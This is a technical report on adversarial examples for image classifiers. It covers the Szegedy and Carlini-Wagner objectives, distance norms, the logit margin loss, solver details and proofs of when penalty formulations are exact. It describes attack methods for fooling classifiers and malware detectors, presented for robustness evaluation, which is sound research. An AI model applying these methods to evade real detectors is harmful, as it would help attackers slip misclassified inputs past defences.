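# Adversarial examples as constrained minimisation: the Szegedy and Carlini-Wagner objectives and the logit margin loss

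## What is being minimised: inputs, logits, distances and target classes

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that the model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier may recognise a photograph but give a different label to an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that every picture they tried had such inputs close to it. In one of their figures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels every altered photograph an ostrich. The idea predates the term, as NIST (2025), the American standards institute, records adversarial examples against spam filters as early as 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

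Szegedy and colleagues also stated a precise problem: among all valid images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, find the one closest to the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this problem but changed the method for solving it. Their attack became a common benchmark, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend starting with it when the distance is Euclidean.

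### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x, with one entry per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. Each entry lies between 0 and 1. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this work, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ten classes. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs, also in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. The result, x + δ, is a valid image only if every entry still lies between 0 and 1, a requirement called the box constraint.

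The network turns the image into one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, Z(x), and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers F(x) that add up to 1:

F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j)

The label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit, since the softmax preserves the order. Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 10, 6 and 2 for a picture of a cat. Their exponentials add up to about 22,437, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities.

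| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | −log(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 22,026.5 | 0.98169 | 0.018 |
| dog | 6 | 403.4 | 0.01798 | 4.018 |
| truck | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00033 | 8.018 |

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged, and a class whose logit is 4 higher than another's is always about 55 times as probable (e⁴ ≈ 54.6).

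The last column is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a given class. Training minimises it for the correct class, and for the cat picture it is already close to zero. An attacker can instead minimise it for a wrong class t, in which case the quantity −log F(x)_t is called the targeted cross-entropy. To make the network classify the cat picture as a dog, the attacker would lower the dog value from 4.018.

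Szegedy and colleagues describe the output of a network trained in this way as a conditional distribution of the label given the input. This interpretation is unreliable once somebody has tampered with the input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) perturbed MNIST digits by up to 0.25 per pixel, and a simple softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of them with an average confidence of 79.3%.

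### Which wrong class?

A targeted adversarial example must be classified as a particular wrong class t, chosen in advance. An untargeted one only has to receive some label other than the correct one. With the three classes above, a search with target "truck" must make the truck logit the largest of the three, while an untargeted search may stop as soon as either the dog or the truck logit exceeds the cat logit. Which kind is relevant depends on the purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious files that pass as benign.

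The two kinds of search are closely related. For a given image, the smallest untargeted perturbation is by definition the smallest of the targeted ones, taken over all wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner therefore regard an untargeted attack as a cheaper, "often less accurate" way of attacking every target in turn and keeping the closest result, and they leave it aside. They report targeted distances under three rules for picking t:

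- average case: draw the target uniformly at random from the wrong classes;
- best case: attack every wrong class and report the one that needed the least change;
- worst case: attack every wrong class and report the one that needed the most.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. A defender who worries about any misclassification should look at the best case, where the model appears least robust. The choice of target class changes the measured distance considerably. For Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, the mean distances are 1.36 (best), 1.76 (average) and 2.60 (worst) on their MNIST network, and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 on their CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet the spread is wider still, from 0.32 to 2.22, although the paper's results table labels those two columns "untargeted" and "least likely". An exhaustive search over ImageNet's 1,000 classes was too slow, so they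 approximated the extremes from 100 randomly drawn targets, which can miss both the easiest class and the hardest.

Accuracy on clean images also affects these averages. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier gets only 80% of its test images right, the best-case attack will have a distance of zero on the other 20%, because those images are already misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 80%. For ImageNet, they used only images that the network initially classified correctly.

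### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Closest" needs a definition, and nearly all of this literature takes one from the family of L_p norms:

‖δ‖_p = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is their Euclidean length. L0 and L∞ are defined separately. L0 is the number of entries that changed, and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any entry. Two perturbations of a four-pixel image show how much these distances can differ.

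| Perturbation δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A perturbation confined to two pixels and one spread evenly over four can have the same L2 norm. Minimising L0 or L1 favours the first, while minimising L∞ favours the second. For the same reason, a model's robustness relative to other models can change with the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model which resists dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones.

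Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate L∞ by the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argue that a classifier should not change its answer if no pixel changes by more than that.

Published distances can be compared only when they are in the same units. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.0 rather than 255. In colour images, their L0 distance counts a pixel once however many of its three channels change. Some earlier work counted each channel separately, which can triple the number. Szegedy and colleagues divide the total squared error by the number of pixels before taking the square root. Their figure of 0.058 for a small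 MNIST network is therefore a root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives an L2 distance of about 1.62.

None of these norms accurately measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) illustrates that slightly rotating or shifting a picture can produce a large L_p distance even though the change is almost invisible to a person. Removing an important edge can alter the picture's appearance considerably at a small L_p distance. Based on behavioural experiments, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) warns against defining "small change" by pixel norms or by several more elaborate substitutes, including structural similarity and distances between the internal features of deep networks. It also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in attacks,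 half of them because other papers had.

Researchers still use L_p norms mainly because they are well defined. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness under an L_p norm does not carry over to more realistic threats, but they judge, without offering proof, that a model which fails under an L_p norm will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. This suggests that L_p distances are useful for comparing models on a common measure, though they are a poor guide to whether a person would notice the change.

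### What the minimum is for

If the nearest misclassified image is far away, no small change can fool the model on that input. This is why robustness is commonly defined as the mean or median of the minimum distance over a set of test images. Random noise is a poor way to estimate this distance. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to MNIST digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units still classified 95% of them correctly. Perturbations they found by search, with an average size of 0.058, made the same network misclassify every training image.

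Finding the true minimum exactly would usually take too much computation, so a solver returns some perturbation that works. The length of that perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a closer adversarial example may exist. A weak search can therefore overestimate the model's robustness but never underestimate it.

Carlini and Wagner's results show how much a weaker attack can overstate robustness. DeepFool, an earlier untargeted method, needed a mean L2 distance of 2.11 to change the label on their MNIST network. Their attack, run against all nine wrong digits with the closest result kept, needed 1.36. Judged by DeepFool alone, the network would seem about 55% more robust than it does under their attack, and 1.36 is itself only an upper bound on the minimum distance. On CIFAR-10 the gap was fivefold, 0.85 against 0.17. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed sound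 under weak attacks but failed under stronger ones. A proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius of a given image would establish a lower bound for that image, but such proofs are much harder to obtain.

Szegedy et al. and Carlini and Wagner both assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can use backpropagation to compute how any output changes with each pixel. Most real attackers have less access than this. Carlini and Wagner still call the assumption realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and transfer adversarial examples from it to the original model. The assumption also suits measuring robustness, because withholding information from the search only loosens the upper bound.

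*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, uses the term "minimum-norm attack" for a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack sets a distortion limit ε in advance and looks for any label change within it, usually by maximising a loss.

### The logit margin

A label is an awkward thing to search with. It stays the same over a whole region of images and then flips, so it gives a solver no hint of whether a small step has helped. The logits do change with small steps, and the logit margin condenses them into one number for a chosen target t:

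m(x) = (largest Z(x)_i among classes i ≠ t) − Z(x)_t

The margin is positive when some other class has a larger logit than the target, and negative when the target has the largest logit. For the cat picture, with logits 10, 6 and 2, the margin is 10 − 6 = 4 if the target is "dog" and 10 − 2 = 8 if the target is "truck". Suppose a perturbation changes the logits to 7.9, 8.2 and 2.4. The margin for "dog" is now 7.9 − 8.2 = −0.3, so the attack has succeeded. For "truck" it is 8.2 − 2.4 = 5.8, because "dog" now has the largest logit. Since the largest competing logit can change from one class to another, the definition takes the maximum over all the other classes instead of comparing the target only with the original label.

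The margin is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the strongest rival's probability to the target's. In the table above, this ratio is 0.98169 / 0.01798, or about 54.6, and its logarithm is 4.

The margin m is a difference between logits, not a distance in the image. The distance to an adversarial example also depends on how quickly m falls as the pixels change. In the simplest case, the logits are linear in the pixels, only one rival class matters and the box constraint has no effect. The smallest L2 perturbation then has length m divided by the steepest rate at which m can fall. If the margin is 4 and the rate is 8 per unit of distance, the length is 0.5. Doubling every logit would raise the margin to 8 and the rate to 16, so the nearest adversarial example would still be 0.5 away.

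## The first formulation: Szegedy et al. and the weighted objective

Szegedy and colleagues start from a classifier f that maps an image to a single label. Given an image x with n entries and a target class t, they look for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Several perturbations may tie for the shortest, and any of them will do. If the classifier already assigns x to class t, the shortest perturbation is zero. In every other case, Szegedy et al. approximate it.

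### Why the label constraint is hard

The condition f(x + δ) = t makes the problem difficult. The label changes only at the boundaries between classes, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and a solver can't use it to decide how to change δ.

The difficulty of the minimisation also depends on the shape of the region. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minimising a distance over a convex set is comparatively easy, because any local minimum is also the global one. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that the untargeted problem is not convex even when the classifier's outputs are linear in the pixels.

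An image with a single pixel x illustrates this. Let the logits be 0 for "cat", 0.3 − x for "dog" and x − 0.7 for "truck". The label is "dog" below 0.3, "truck" above 0.7 and "cat" in between. The images not labelled "cat" form two separate intervals, and the midpoint of 0.1 (labelled "dog") and 0.9 (labelled "truck") is labelled "cat".

Fixing the target removes this problem for a linear classifier, because the region where one linear score exceeds all the others is always convex. The problem remains for a deep network, because the region it assigns to "dog" can have bends, holes and separate parts, and a solver that finds the nearest point of one part may miss a closer part.

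### The weighted objective

Szegedy and colleagues therefore remove the label constraint and add a loss to the objective:

minimise λ|δ| + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Szegedy and colleagues call the weight c, but this report uses λ to avoid confusion with the weight that Carlini and Wagner later put on the loss. The loss can be any continuous function that measures how far the network is from predicting t. Szegedy and colleagues don't specify one, while Tabacof and Valle use the targeted cross-entropy. Unlike the predicted label, the loss changes with every small step, so it has a gradient a solver can follow.

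The weight λ determines how much the loss must fall to justify one more unit of distance. No single value suits every image, so an inner loop minimises the objective for a fixed λ, and an outer loop adjusts λ and repeats the minimisation. Szegedy and colleagues note that this procedure would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally is not.

### The inner loop: L-BFGS-B

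For a fixed λ, the task is to minimise one function of n pixel values, each bounded above and below. Szegedy and colleagues do this with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno).

L-BFGS approximates Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to work out how far to move in each direction, but needs less computation and memory. For an image, the second derivatives fill an n × n matrix. Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier whose input has 221 × 221 × 3 = 146,523 entries, so the matrix would have had more than 21 billion. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its most recent steps. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 steps, each stored as two vectors of length n, for a total of about 4.4 million numbers.

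*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out the algorithm without the box. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the objective with respect to the pixels, by backpropagation.
2. Choose the direction d = −Hg, where H approximates the inverse of the second-derivative matrix.
3. Choose a step length α, trying 1 first. The step must lower the objective by at least a set fraction of what the gradient predicts, and the slope along d must have become sufficiently less steep.
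4. Store the change in the image and the change in the gradient, discard the oldest pair if the memory is full, and update H.

The box changes how the algorithm chooses a direction. In the L-BFGS-B code of JAXopt, an optimisation library, the solver first follows the direction of steepest descent. When a pixel reaches 0 or 1, it stays there while the others continue, so the path bends. The solver finds the Cauchy point, which is the first minimum along this path of a quadratic approximation to the objective. It then keeps the pixels that have reached a bound fixed and minimises the approximation over the rest. On MNIST the bounds matter from the first iteration, because most of a digit's background is exactly 0 and can only get brighter.

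The solver stops when an iteration lowers the objective by less than a set relative threshold. In the copy of L-BFGS-B included in CP2K, a chemistry simulation program, the user sets this threshold as a multiple of machine precision. The suggested multiple for moderate accuracy is 10⁷, which in double precision is a relative decrease of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Tabacof and Valle also limited each run to 150 iterations.

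L-BFGS is designed for smooth functions, but the plain distance |δ| has a kink at δ = 0, where a search from the original image begins. When Carlini and Wagner restate the 2013 method, they square the distance. This removes the kink but also changes the scale of λ, so weights from the two versions are not comparable.

### The outer loop: which way to move the weight

Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the "minimum" c > 0 at which the solution receives the target label. Taken literally, this is the wrong direction. Their c multiplies the distance, so a smaller value penalises distance less and makes the perturbation longer.

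The earlier case of a margin of 4 that falls by 8 per unit of distance, with the nearest adversarial example 0.5 away, shows the effect. If there are only two classes, the targeted cross-entropy equals log(1 + eᵐ), so the objective at distance d is

λd + log(1 + e^(4 − 8d))

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the solver stops where the target's probability is 1 − λ/8. If λ is above about 7.86, no move away from the original image lowers the objective. Without the box constraint, the solutions are as follows.

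| λ | Distance | Margin m | Target probability | Target label reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.018 | no |
| 6 | 0.363 | 1.10 | 0.250 | no |
| 3.9 | 0.506 | −0.05 | 0.513 | yes |
| 2 | 0.637 | −1.10 | 0.750 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.046 | −4.37 | 0.988 | yes |
| 0.01 | 1.335 | −6.68 | 0.999 | yes |

Every positive λ below 4 succeeds, so there is no smallest successful weight. Decreasing λ towards zero lengthens the perturbation until the box constraint limits it. The search should instead look for the largest λ that still yields the target label, which here leads to the correct distance of 0.5.

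This holds beyond the example, provided that the inner loop finds the true minimum. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the solutions for two weights λ₁ < λ₂, with losses L₁ and L₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

λ₁|δ₁| + L₁ ≤ λ₁|δ₂| + L₂

λ₂|δ₂| + L₂ ≤ λ₂|δ₁| + L₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(|δ₂| − |δ₁|) ≤ 0, so the solution for the larger weight is never longer than the solution for the smaller weight.

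The word "minimum" would be correct if c multiplied the loss, so it may be a slip. The short perturbations in the paper suggest that the actual search was for the largest c that still produced the target label, but this can't be confirmed from the text.

Tabacof and Valle avoid the problem by putting their weight, C, on the cross-entropy, so C corresponds to 1/λ and the lowest successful value is the best. They start from a very small C and double it until the attack succeeds. They then bisect between zero, which always fails, and the successful value until the interval is small enough. Each run of L-BFGS-B starts from the previous solution to save time.

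In the two-class example, the threshold is C = 0.25. Doubling C from 0.01 fails at 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, then succeeds at 0.32 with a distance of 0.556. Bisection fails again at 0.16 and then at 0.24, but succeeds at 0.28 and 0.26, reducing the distance to 0.527 and then 0.510.

On a neural network, L-BFGS-B may stop at a different local minimum for each weight, so a better weight can produce a longer perturbation. The loss also does not fully determine the label. Among ten classes, a target with probability 0.2 is the predicted label if every other class has less, but a target with probability 0.45 is not if another class has 0.5. Tabacof and Valle's algorithm returns the perturbation from its last success, which need not be the shortest it found. Keeping the shortest successful one is safer and adds almost no computation.

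Later descriptions differ on the direction:

- Carlini and Wagner keep the weight on the distance but define the goal as the value that gives the closest adversarial example, found by bisection or a similar method. This is correct wherever the weight stands.
- *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also puts c on the distance, but describes trying larger and larger values until the attack succeeds. Starting from a small c, that procedure would stop immediately with a needlessly long perturbation. Starting above the threshold, it would normally never succeed.
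- MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* cites Tabacof and Valle as its reference. It has the same default of 150 solver iterations, with 30 rounds for the outer search.
- CleverHans' *attacks module*, part of an open-source library of attacks, has a binary search with defaults of 5 steps, 1,000 iterations and an initial constant of 0.01. The documentation describes the constant as a trade-off between the norm and the cross-entropy, without specifying which of them it multiplies.

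According to the same library's documentation, a smaller constant in the Carlini-Wagner attack gives lower distortion, as expected if the constant multiplies the loss. The L-BFGS constant has the same name and starting value, so it probably works the same way. The code is still worth checking before adjusting the constant, because changing it in the wrong direction produces valid adversarial examples at larger distances than necessary, with no error message.

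### The distortions reported in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to bring each of six MNIST classifiers to 0% accuracy on its training set. The table lists their per-pixel root-mean-square distortions and the equivalent L2 distances, which are 28 times as large.

| Model | Test error | Distortion per pixel | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear softmax, weight decay 10⁻⁴ | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
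| linear softmax, weight decay 10⁻² | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| linear softmax, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

Among the linear models, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) more than doubled the distance but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The networks with two hidden layers were the most accurate, yet tiny perturbations fooled them. All six distances are upper bounds from one solver. They are not directly comparable with the 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner report for MNIST, because that figure is for a different network.

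For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.006508. If this figure is also a root-mean-square change per pixel, it amounts to less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. AlexNet takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the L2 distance would be about 2.5. That is larger than the 1.62 for the smallest MNIST network, although the change per pixel is about a ninth as large.

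Random noise did far less damage, even at much higher levels than the 0.3 mentioned earlier. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range of a pixel, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

### Lowering a score within a distance limit

A minimum-distance search ends just across the boundary of the target class, so its result may not work on a slightly different model. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network, with an average size of 0.062, caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the other. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of that size.

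Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* first appeared in 2013, had a similar objection to stopping at the boundary: a defender could defeat such an attack by slightly moving the decision threshold. They therefore limited the distance and looked for the altered input x′ with the lowest classifier score g, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones:

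minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

Their algorithm follows the gradient of g and projects the result back whenever it exceeds the distance limit d_max, so it is a fixed-budget attack. The two formulations are closely linked because the smallest d_max at which g can become negative is the minimum distance to the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, with d_max as the maximum number of keywords an attacker could add. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every file past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but they attributed this to flat regions of g, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Vanishing gradients later also caused attacks using the 2013 objective of Szegedy and colleagues to fail on networks trained with defensive distillation.

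## When the penalised problem has the same answer as the constrained one

Replacing the label constraint with a weighted loss makes the problem easier for a solver, but the solution may be a different image. Szegedy and colleagues state that their method would find the exact nearest image if the loss were convex. Carlini and Wagner, who put the weight c on the loss, make a broader claim that for some c > 0, the optimal solution of the weighted problem matches that of the constrained one. Neither paper gives a proof, and both claims fail in examples small enough to solve by hand. With the margin loss, however, the second claim holds for any network built from ReLUs (rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero), provided that some valid image receives the target label.

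The worked examples in this section and the application to ReLU networks are original calculations based on theorems from the literature on exact penalties.

### From a label to an inequality

Carlini and Wagner first replace the label constraint with an inequality, using a function f such that the network assigns the perturbed image x′ to the target class if and only if f(x′) ≤ 0. Both directions of "if and only if" matter. If f were zero or negative at an image with another label, a solver could return that image even though the attack had failed. If f were positive at an image with the target label, the inequality would exclude that image, even if it were the nearest one.

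If f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when the classifier assigns x′ to the target class, minimising the distance subject to f(x′) ≤ 0 is the original problem in different notation. The logit margin m meets this condition if ties are assigned to the target class. So does max(m, 0), the margin loss with κ = 0, also called a hinge.

The targeted cross-entropy can meet the requirement only when there are two classes. The model then predicts the target when its probability is at least 0.5, or equivalently when the cross-entropy is at most log 2 ≈ 0.693, so subtracting log 2 gives a valid f. With more classes, the same target probability can be the highest for one input but not for another, so no constant gives f the right sign for every input. Carlini and Wagner compare seven candidates for f, some of which also fail the requirement as printed.

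The second step moves f into the objective:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D is the chosen distance. The requirement on f is not enough to show that this step gives an equivalent problem, because it fixes only the sign of f. The solution also depends on how steeply f rises outside the target region and on whether it keeps falling inside.

### One competing class

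Suppose that only one other class competes with the target, and that moving the image a distance s in the best direction gives a margin of m = 4 − 2s. The target draws level at s = 2, so the true minimum distance is 2. Carlini and Wagner square the distance in their L2 attack. With the hinge as the loss, the problem becomes

minimise s² + c·max(4 − 2s, 0)

When s is below 2, the slope of this objective is 2s − 2c, so for c below 2 the solution is s = c. Above s = 2, the hinge is zero and increasing s only adds distance, so the solution is s = 2 for every c of 2 or more.

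The cross-entropy with one competitor is log(1 + eᵐ), which is still positive when the target class has the larger logit. The objective s² + c·log(1 + e^(4 − 2s)) is lowest where s equals c times the probability of the competing class. At s = 2 that probability is one half, so only c = 4 gives the constrained solution, s = 2.

The table also includes the square of the hinge, for which the solution is s = 8c/(1 + 4c).

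| c | s with max(m, 0) | s with cross-entropy | s with max(m, 0)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.778 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.882 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 1.951 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.64 | 1.995 |

The hinge is an exact penalty, so any weight at or above some finite value gives the same minimiser as the constrained problem. With the cross-entropy, the minimiser stops short of the decision boundary when c is below 4 and goes past it when c is above 4. Bisection over c can approach 4, so the cross-entropy can still approach the constrained answer in this example, but less conveniently.

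With the squared hinge max(m, 0)², the penalised problem does not have the same answer as the constrained one at any weight c. Even at c = 100, its solution is just short of the boundary, and the other class still has the higher logit. The squared hinge is zero exactly when the input is classified as the target, so it meets Carlini and Wagner's requirement and is a counterexample to their claim as stated.

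The squared hinge fails because it is flat at the boundary. *Exact penalty functions in nonlinear programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) requires a penalty to rise at a positive rate as soon as the constraint is violated, but a square's initial rate is zero. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) explains why smooth penalties generally have this problem. A penalty that is zero where the constraint holds and positive elsewhere has its minimum at the solution, so if it is smooth, its slope there is zero. It therefore can't balance the distance term, which in the example has a slope of 4 at s = 2. Adding the plain hinge to its square restores the kink, and the sum is exact from c = 2 onwards.

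However, exact penalties have no derivative at the kink. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, says that this can prevent fast convergence near the solution, and that it led to a long controversy over the use of exact penalties in algorithms.

A penalty can also be exact but useless for gradient-based optimisation. Let f be 0 when the target wins and 1 otherwise. The penalised objective is then c at the original image and 4 at s = 2, so every c above 4 gives the right minimiser. But f, like the label, is constant on each side of the boundary, so its gradient there is zero.

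The cross-entropy can miss the solution at every weight too, even with a single competitor. This happens if the margin is still 4 − 2s up to s = 2 but then falls ten times as fast, as −20(s − 2). Such changes of slope are normal in a network. The hinge is zero beyond the boundary, so it is still exact from c = 2. For the cross-entropy to stop at s = 2, c would have to be at least 4 to bring the image that far and at most 0.4 to keep it from going further, which is impossible. As c increases past about 1.83, the penalised solution jumps from about s = 1.4 to about s = 2.1.

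### What determines the threshold

The hinge's threshold of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the minimum squared distance falls as the constraint is relaxed. If the attacker could stop at a margin of r instead of 0, the required distance would be (4 − r)/2 and its square (4 − r)²/4, which falls by 2 per unit of r at r = 0. With a penalty weight below 2, stopping at a small positive margin reduces the squared distance by more than it adds in penalty, so the penalised minimum falls short of the constraint. Han and Mangasarian use a norm of the multipliers as the lower bound on the penalty weight in the general case.

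When the margin is linear in the pixels and the objective uses squared distance, the threshold weight is 2d/g, where d is the true minimum distance and g is the rate at which the margin falls. Multiplying all logits by ten does not move the nearest adversarial example, but it reduces the threshold to a tenth. An image twice as far from the boundary needs twice the weight if g is the same. Citing earlier work, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models, which is consistent with this formula.

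Carlini and Wagner state the general problem with the norm rather than its square. In the example, the objective becomes s + c·max(4 − 2s, 0), which has a constant slope of 1 − 2c from s = 0 to s = 2. The best distance is therefore 0 when c is below 0.5 and 2 when c is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every distance from 0 to 2 gives the same value.

The hinge is still exact, but the solution jumps directly from 0 to 2. The threshold is now 1/g, which does not depend on the distance to the boundary.

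### Several competing classes

With more than two classes, the cross-entropy has a problem that no choice of c can fix, even when the logits are linear. Take a target t and two other classes, a and b, and let the image move by u and v in two perpendicular directions. The logits are

Z_t = 0, Z_a = 2 − 2u, Z_b = −2v

At the original image, (0, 0), class a leads by 2 and class b is level with the target. The target wins or ties when u ≥ 1 and v ≥ 0. The nearest such point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Moving in the v direction only lowers class b, which was not ahead of the target.

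The hinge is max(2 − 2u, −2v, 0). With the squared distance, the solution to the penalised problem is (c, 0) when c is below 1 and (1, 0) when c is at least 1.

The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(2 − 2u) + e^(−2v)), which falls when either competitor's logit falls, so part of the perturbation goes into lowering b's logit. At the minimum, u is c times the probability of a, and v is c times the probability of b. Both increase with c, and the attack first succeeds when u reaches 1. At that point v = e^(−2v), so v ≈ 0.426.

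The first successful solution is thus (1, 0.426), at c ≈ 2.43. Its length is √(1 + 0.426²) ≈ 1.087, which is 8.7% longer than necessary. Smaller values of c fail, and larger ones lengthen the perturbation further.

The error grows with the number of classes. Suppose there are eight classes like b, each with its own perpendicular direction, for ten in total, as in MNIST. At the first success, u is still 1, and the eight other movements are each 0.426. The length is now √(1 + 8 × 0.426²) ≈ 1.57, which is 57% more than the true minimum of 1. Real networks don't have such neatly separated directions, so 57% is an example, not an estimate of the usual error.

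The cross-entropy in this example is convex because the logits are linear in u and v. A convex loss is therefore not enough to guarantee that the penalised and constrained problems have the same answer, and the claim by Szegedy and colleagues is false as stated.

The missing condition follows from a property of every weighted problem, convex or not. If an image minimises distance + c × loss, no closer image can have an equal or lower loss, because its sum would be smaller. The solution is therefore the nearest image whose loss is at or below some level. It is also the nearest image with the target label if the images at or below that level are exactly the ones with that label.

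In the example, the penalised problem with cross-entropy has a different answer from the constrained one. The constrained answer is (1, 0), where all three classes have a probability of one third and the cross-entropy is log 3. The point (0.81, 0.30) has about the same cross-entropy and lies only 0.86 from the original, so the weighted objective is lower there, even though class a still has the highest probability.

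A suitable weight exists if the loss is convex, its level set matches the target region, and some valid image has a loss strictly below the level, which is the usual form of Slater's condition. Han and Mangasarian prove a stronger result for exact penalties in convex problems. Under a generalised version of Slater's condition, every weight at or above a finite threshold gives a global minimum. Szegedy and colleagues' claim therefore holds for a linear classifier with two classes and the cross-entropy loss, or with any number of classes and the hinge loss.

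*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported distances for six MNIST classifiers, three of which were linear softmax models with ten classes. For these three, the cross-entropy is convex in the pixels. If that was the loss used, their reported distances could exceed the true minima even if the solver worked perfectly.

### Why a finite weight is enough for a ReLU network

The margin of a deep network is not convex, so the result for convex problems does not apply. For ReLU networks, a four-step argument uses a different property in place of convexity.

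1. **The margin is piecewise affine.** The space of images divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling all preserve this property. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Carlini and Wagner contain only such layers before the softmax. The margin takes a maximum and a difference of logits, so it is piecewise affine as well.

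2. **The box constraint fits into the same function.** Let h(x′) be the largest of m(x′) and all the values −x′_i and x′_i − 1. This function is piecewise affine, and it is zero or negative exactly at the valid images where the target wins or ties. Call this set T. Inside the box, the added terms are never positive, so max(h, 0) equals max(m, 0).

3. **The hinge grows at least in proportion to the distance from T.** Dolgopolik (2022), in *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions*, proves that every piecewise affine function has an error bound on any bounded set, whether or not the function is convex, as long as it is zero or negative somewhere. Applied to h on the box, this means that a number τ > 0 exists such that max(m(x′), 0) ≥ τ·dist(x′, T) for every valid image x′.

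4. **A large enough weight makes stopping early unprofitable.** Let d be the minimum distance from the original image x to T, and take any valid image x′ outside T, at a distance r from it. Going from x to x′ and then on to T covers at least d, so ‖x′ − x‖ + r ≥ d. The hinge at x′ is at least τr. If c is greater than 1/τ, then c times the hinge is greater than r, and the objective at x′ exceeds d. At the nearest point of T the hinge is zero and the objective is exactly d. Every minimiser therefore lies in T, at the minimum distance.

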